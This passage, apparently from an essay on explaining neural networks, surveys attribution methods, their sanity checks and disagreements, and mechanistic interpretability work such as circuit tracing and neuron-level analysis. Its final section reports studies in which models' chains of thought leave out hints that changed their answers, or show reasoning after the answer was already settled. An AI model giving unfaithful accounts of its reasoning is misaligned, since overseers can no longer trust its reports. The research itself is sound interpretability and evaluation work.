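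The choice of distance measure mattered a great deal in a test on a small network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The researchers asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. An ordinary distance measure produced absurd answers, including grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Their preferred measure, with race restricted to the two values in the data, gave sensible ones. For example, one black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

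That result is good evidence that the network's predictions for black students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students. A counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the two lenders. Suppose both approve anyone who scores at least 0.5. Lender A could tell the applicant with both factors, "If your credit history had been poor, we would have refused you." Lender B would have to say, "If your income and your credit history had both been poor, we would have refused you." These statements are true and easy to follow, and they show how much more secure her approval is with B. But A's statement omits that it would also have refused her if her income had been poor. She would need a second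 counterfactual to learn that, and a model with 200 inputs could have a great many. The statements also don't explain how either lender calculates its score.

The method works very well for the toy lender with nine numbers. The refused applicant with a steady income would have scored 0.92 and got the loan if she had not missed a payment, which gives a reason for the refusal that could not be seen in the weights. The method is harder to apply to images, because the smallest change that alters a network's answer is often a faint speckle that nobody can see, and the altered picture may not resemble any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data.

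### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Two closely related tools use the gradient as well as the model's inputs and outputs. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Computing it efficiently requires the model's weights, because it involves working backwards through the network's layers.

A saliency map shows the size of the score's gradient at every pixel of an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. Making a map takes only one backward pass through the network. But gradients only describe the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. For someone with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, although income is the only reason for the score.

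Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In practice, a computer takes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line and averages the results. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

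The two methods can still disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, one for income and one for credit history. The baseline sets both to 0, and the applicant has 1 for income and 3 for credit history. Integrated gradients assign the whole score to income, because a little more income would raise it and a little more credit history would not. Shapley values split it equally, because raising either number alone from the baseline leaves the score at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

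### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. After each stage, they remade the maps and compared them with the originals.

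Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its relation to the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape can appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

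In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit, as if its shape explained the answer. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the right object, but an edge detector does that too.

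Later work has cast some doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to more recent methods but omits one common similarity measure, because a 2023 study found that such scores can stay misleadingly high. So failing the test does not prove that a method is faulty, and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, a method can pass and still be no use for the task at hand.

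Newer methods do not always do better. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces several and tests them by randomising the last three layers of an image network. With one method, SplitLRP, the ranking of pixels by importance barely changed, with a correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after randomisation. Only one of the three similarity measures showed much change.

Another check is to start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in order of their scores, highest first. If the scores are right, the network's confidence should rise quickly. But Sundararajan and colleagues object to the related practice of altering the top-scoring pixels, because the altered image may be unlike any the network was trained on, and that alone could change its output.

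*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of its inputs. It measured how well SHAP identified the features involved in a known edit, using 100 pairs of examples that differed by such an edit and a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something and 0.520 when it removed something. Integrated gradients did no better. SHAP may therefore give useful clues about some changes and almost none about others, even within one model.

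### When the tools disagree

People often run several explanation tools on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen explanations conflict. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

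Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients) on four datasets. One dataset contained records of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had rated, and the researchers trained a neural network to reproduce its high or low ratings from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. With only seven facts, the researchers could run all 128 combinations and calculate the Shapley values exactly, so sampling noise in KernelSHAP did not cause the disagreement.

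The conflicts were worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

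The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how a small change in the input would affect the output, while the second divides the output among the input features, so they could both be right. But this can't explain every disagreement, and the scores alone don't show which quantity they measure.

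Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts where it was an option. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third amounted to saying that the explanation matched their intuition. The second reason is especially worrying because if people keep the explanation that fits what they already believed, the tool will seldom reveal that a model is doing something unexpected.

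Researchers have recently tried to measure how much of the variation comes from the tools themselves. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in one test on synthetic data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) computes thousands of explanations to compare each tool's random noise with the effect of describing the same data differently, for instance by sorting a number into bands. A model's owner can also manipulate such explanations to make a biased model appear harmless.

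### What a query can settle

Despite all this, the tools are popular for good reasons. They need little computing power. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of a thousand decision trees. The tools also need no cooperation from whoever built the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists uses in neuroscience, physics, economics and medicine, among other fields.

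Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can also find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right 94 per cent of the time on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57 per cent. A rough list of the words the program used was enough to reveal the problem, without a precise account of how it worked.

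LIME also did well in a more systematic check, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any prediction. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of the words that mattered. This is good evidence that it can identify which features a model used, but weaker evidence that it can show how the model combined them. A tool could correctly name both factors for Lender A and Lender B without distinguishing between the lenders.

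In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that nobody can properly contest a decision through LIME or SHAP, because they would be disputing an approximation made by a separate procedure. This is a serious objection to attribution scores, since an applicant who doubts that her income contributed 0.3 has no single test that would prove the figure wrong. The objection is much weaker against counterfactuals, which are definite claims about the model itself. If a lender says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can enter that figure to check.

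Even a correct counterfactual describes the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes and used it to produce statements about what a woman's risk score would be if her insulin level were different. The network would give that score, but changing her insulin might not change her risk of diabetes. Oh and Jin argue that improving the explanation cannot solve this problem. In their view, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by other means.

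The refused applicant is asking about the model, so this limitation matters less to her. The expert could tell her which changes would have taken her from 0.41 to 0.50, and whether a different postcode was one of them. But the expert also wanted to know whether the network was using the postcode as a clue to house prices or to ethnicity, and the design of these tools limits what they can show about that. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. SHAP also meets this requirement, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If one network estimated house prices internally, another estimated ethnicity, and their outputs always matched, SHAP and integrated gradients would each give the same explanation for both networks.

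## Has any trained network been fully explained as it stands?

Researchers have explained almost everything that at least one trained network does, but that network was tiny and could only add. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, examines what happens inside a network between input and output. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. If two networks give identical outputs, looking inside is the only way to learn that one estimates house prices along the way and the other estimates ethnicity.

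### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12, so 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 61 comes after 60.

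The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. At first it memorised the training sums and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. It must have learned a general method, which the researchers worked out from its weights and activations.

The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the first layer stores the angle's sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the "modulo 113" takes care of itself. The middle layers combine the sines and cosines using two identities from school trigonometry:

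cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each *c*, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the weights can store them and the last step is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

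A single frequency would leave some wrong answers almost level with the right one, so the network uses five. Here is how they handle 60 + 70, with angles in 113ths of a full turn:

| Frequency | Angle for 60 | Angle for 70 | Sum | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49 | 76 | 12 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 66 | 77 | 30 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 87 | 45 | 19 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 34 | 2 | 36 | 1 | 0.99 |
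| 52 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 1 | −0.42 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, which is nearly as good as 17. But over all five frequencies, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4. (The real network gives the last two frequencies somewhat more weight than the others.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways, since it could have fit by coincidence. They found that the weights leading from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula that involves only one frequency. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values from the formulas, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy stayed the same. The loss rose sharply when they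 deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, but fell by 70 per cent when they deleted everything except those five. This suggests that most of what the account leaves out was not helping the network's performance.

This is functional transparency in Creel's sense, since it identifies the algorithm, and much of structural transparency, since it shows which parts carry out which steps. The analysis left the model unchanged, because the replacements and deletions were temporary. Copies saved earlier in training also revealed what querying could not have, that the trigonometric method took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still performed poorly on new sums.

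The account doesn't fit 79 of the neurons well, and the five frequencies explain only 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. I don't think these gaps matter much for a network whose every answer anyone can check. The bigger problem is that the conditions were so favourable. The researchers knew exactly what the network computed and mathematicians had long understood the subject, yet the analysis still took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits to do much harder tasks. A lender's network may not contain anything as simple as a trigonometric identity.

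An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. As its title suggests, though, the paper looks for a single abstract algorithm behind all these mechanisms.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number do so by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. Multiplication had seemed to be a counterexample to all this because the analysis that worked for addition found every frequency present at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. When the researchers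 used a mathematical transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons sorted into clean groups. The network had looked opaque because people were describing it in the wrong terms, and it's hard to know in advance how often that is true of other networks.

### Why language models looked harder

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its neuron layers process the information at each token. Both kinds of layer read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token.

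The obvious way to study such a model is to find out what each neuron responds to, but early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how bad things looked in 2023. When researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rated neurons in a small language model for how well a person could interpret them, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

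The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so no neuron stands for anything on its own. If a sentence mentions a cat and some bread, the three activations would be 1, 2 and 1. Neurons 1 and 3 are then both active, although the sentence doesn't mention a chair.

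A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active items, usually called features, from a large learned list. In the example, it would turn the readings 1, 2, 1 into "cat, bread". It has two parts. The first calculates a strength *fᵢ* for every item on the list and sets negative values to zero. The second multiplies each item's own pattern of activations by its strength and adds the results up, to give an approximation x̂ of the original activations x. In the classic version, training minimises

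‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many items. Researchers choose λ to set the trade-off between them. A large λ keeps only a few items active at a time, so people can read them, but the reconstruction loses information. If λ is small, the reconstruction is accurate but uses so many items that it is hardly easier to read than the neurons. After training, a person or another language model labels each item by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

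The list has known faults. An autoencoder may split one concept into several narrower items. A general item may also fail to activate on cases that a more specific item covers, so that an item labelled "city" does not activate on some cities. Whatever the reconstruction misses remains unexplained.

### Tracing a computation through a substitute

A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token, as follows:

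1. Train a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the model's neuron layers add to the residual stream. This gives a substitute whose features are easier to read than neurons. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one.
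3. Wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's, add a correction, so that the final output is exactly the same.
4. Draw an arrow from one active feature to another, showing how much the first contributes to the second.
5. Remove the features and arrows that matter least to the output, and group similar features by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

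Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or identified the state first. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

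The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real. Feature attribution applied to the input could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model had represented Texas before answering.

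In a second case, the researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found this kind of planning ahead in about half of the poems they examined.

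These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found most consistently that the model is complex. A faithful description would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and the diagrams that people can read are heavily simplified versions of it. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows before anyone groups the nodes by hand.

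Some of what the graphs omit can be measured. The largest substitute for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, even with an average of 235 features active on each token. In a test on a smaller model, without the corrections from step 3, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. The corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

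Attention is a larger omission, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Even a very simple model can continue with "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. An attribution graph would show only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to that word. They found many cases where this problem made the graphs "essentially useless".

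The substitute can also get the right answer in a different way from the original. In one comparison, a version of the substitute with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen, each activating the next. The version that Ameisen and colleagues preferred collapsed the chain into a single early step. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer. Intervening on features usually had roughly the effects predicted from the graphs, but the discrepancies grew over successive layers.

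According to Neuronpedia, a website for sharing such work, other groups have since rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download, including small ones from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Outside experts can therefore use it without the developer's help if they have the weights and someone has trained the substitute.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking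 explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

Guided backpropagation, a less ambitious tool, failed this same test. An autoencoder may find sensible features in a random network because text has a lot of structure of its own, some of which the network passes on. It could find a feature that activates on legal vocabulary, for example, although the network has learned nothing about law. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the model learned, but the usual summary scores often can't separate them from artefacts. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

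Meloux and colleagues extend their warning even to causal analyses, which intervene on the network. They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. I find the Dallas experiment harder to dismiss than most, because swapping one state for another produced a specific and correct new answer, and a random network has no correct answers to redirect. But each claim needs its own experiment of this kind, and very few have been run for the millions of labelled features in a list.

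Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the raw activations, which researchers fit to labelled examples. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. The finding is some evidence that the features aren't the units in which the model computes, since one would expect such units to be more useful for detection. It doesn't show that the features are false, because a tool can describe a model correctly and still be a poor detector.

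### Back to the neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. During 2026, several groups concluded that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. Given "The athlete that the managers like", a model should continue with "does", not "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. To test a proposed circuit, they set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations and checked whether the model still gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set only the circuit's neurons to their averages and checked whether that difference disappeared.

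In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and it was as small as the circuits that sparse autoencoders produce. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured each neuron layer's output, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Measuring the activations individually, before they are mixed, made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of scoring each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap in size. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

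Using neurons avoids one of the main weaknesses of attribution graphs. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so they introduce no reconstruction error, and nobody needs to train features first. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed clearly worse than their own features, but Arora and colleagues' results suggest that such comparisons depend a good deal on the measure used.

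Cammarata goes much further, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In this view, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons that started with one idea and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

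The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Its most striking result also concerns a changed model. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network, became readable, but only after Cammarata altered the design and retrained it. That supports the claim that opacity isn't inevitable, but it doesn't help explain the original network.

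*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more detailed evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many blocks of neurons called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

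In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

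Reading neurons has practical limits too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons were better than keyword searches at picking out harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found much the same shortfall with sparse autoencoders.

Even if every neuron were readable, there would still be many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Reading 286,000 neurons at ten an hour, the rate TrueAllele's founder assumed for lines of code,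 would take more than fourteen years of full-time work and cover the prediction of only one token.

Only some of those neurons matter for any particular question, as the 200 for verb agreement show, and AI agents can read much faster than people. Still, the number of neurons is a serious obstacle to claiming that a large network is transparent just because its parts are.

Researchers also disagree about where superposition occurs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, earlier researchers were right about superposition but looked for it in the wrong place. An investigator could then read the neurons directly but would still need another tool for the residual stream, which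 connects them.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the original reasons for the research, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating more of it. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may be of little use for this if the trouble starts with an input unlike any in the sample. The verb-agreement circuit has a similar limitation, since Arora and colleagues tested it on four simple types of sentence.

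The phrase "natural opacity" looks slightly misleading, because this opacity depends partly on the tools available. Specialists can now explain the network that adds modulo 113, the one that multiplies, and parts of large language models. In Chesterman's terms, these have moved from natural to merely complex opacity without any change to their weights. "Impossible to explain" is therefore too strong as a general claim about trained networks. "Difficult" is still right, and nobody has yet shown that the difficulty will go away for most of what a large model does.

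### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Chesterman's own example is DeepMind's AlphaGo. The closest attempt to explain a system like it concerns AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Nanda and colleagues recount a 2021 study by McGrath and others, which found that AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. This helps explain AlphaZero's play where its concepts match human ones, but not the moves that puzzled the experts.

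Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for those in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, published in PNAS in 2025. When AlphaZero considers a chess position, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along a continuation it preferred with those along one it judged to be worse, and treated any pattern that was consistently stronger in the first as a candidate concept. They kept the concepts that distinguished AlphaZero's games from human ones and that they could teach, by example, to a weaker version of the program. The teaching test is a good safeguard against meaningless patterns, which shouldn't help the weaker version choose better moves in new positions.

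The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each player first attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better in the last round than in the first. Four players are too few to show how well the method would work in general, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions.

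The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, not from verbal definitions of the concepts. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts than that anyone can put them into words, as a court or a rejected applicant would need. It also recovered only some of the concepts, and AlphaZero's choice of move also depends on its search through possible continuations. But the researchers found these concepts in a finished program without altering it, and strong players could use them, which nobody had achieved with AlphaGo's strategies in 2016.

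## Can a model's internal activity be translated into words?

Researchers can now describe what a language model is computing in ordinary words, but these descriptions often contain false statements that readers can't distinguish from true ones by their wording. A reliable description would be much more useful to a judge or a rejected applicant than a list of 200 neurons. The simplest source is what the model writes about its own reasoning. Two newer methods from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoder, start from the model's activations instead.

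### What the model writes about itself

When a language model is asked why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation as it does any other text, and nothing forces that explanation to match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. But when they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

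Reasoning models look more promising, because their developers train them to write a long "chain of thought" before answering, and the answer can depend on what they wrote. But this text is only part of the computation. Each token comes from a pass through all the network's layers, and something in the prompt can affect the answer through those layers without appearing in the chain of thought. Training also mostly rewards correct answers, not accurate accounts of how the model reached them.

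Researchers test for such omissions by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the answer switches to B, the hint changed it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in a chain of thought is not evidence of its honesty.

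Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

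These percentages depend on the grading method. Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so comparisons with the 2025 figures are rough. A keyword count also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

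The hint test also detects only the omission of a cause that the researchers planted. A chain of thought could mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks with no planted hints. One warning sign is a model that gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

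A chain of thought can also hide when the model settled on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire and Harvard, followed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in three ways. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they asked another language model whether the unfinished text revealed an answer yet.

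On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On one question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe was over 90 per cent confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

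Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the outside reader improved as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. DeepSeek-R1 was also less than half as likely to backtrack or reconsider at any given step when the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that backtracking and reconsidering usually reflect real uncertainty.

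The model might still be checking its work after a probe can read its answer, so an early answer doesn't prove that the rest of the text is unnecessary. But on the recall questions, stopping as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident cut the text by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy, so most of the text added little to accuracy. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence on problems hard enough that the model needs the steps, and a routine loan refusal may well be too easy to need them.

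### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turn activations into lists of words. At a language model's final layer, a fixed table of weights, W, converts the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Activations in the middle layers are in a different format, so applying W to them directly often gives nonsense. The lens first estimates how a small change in a middle layer would carry through to the final one:

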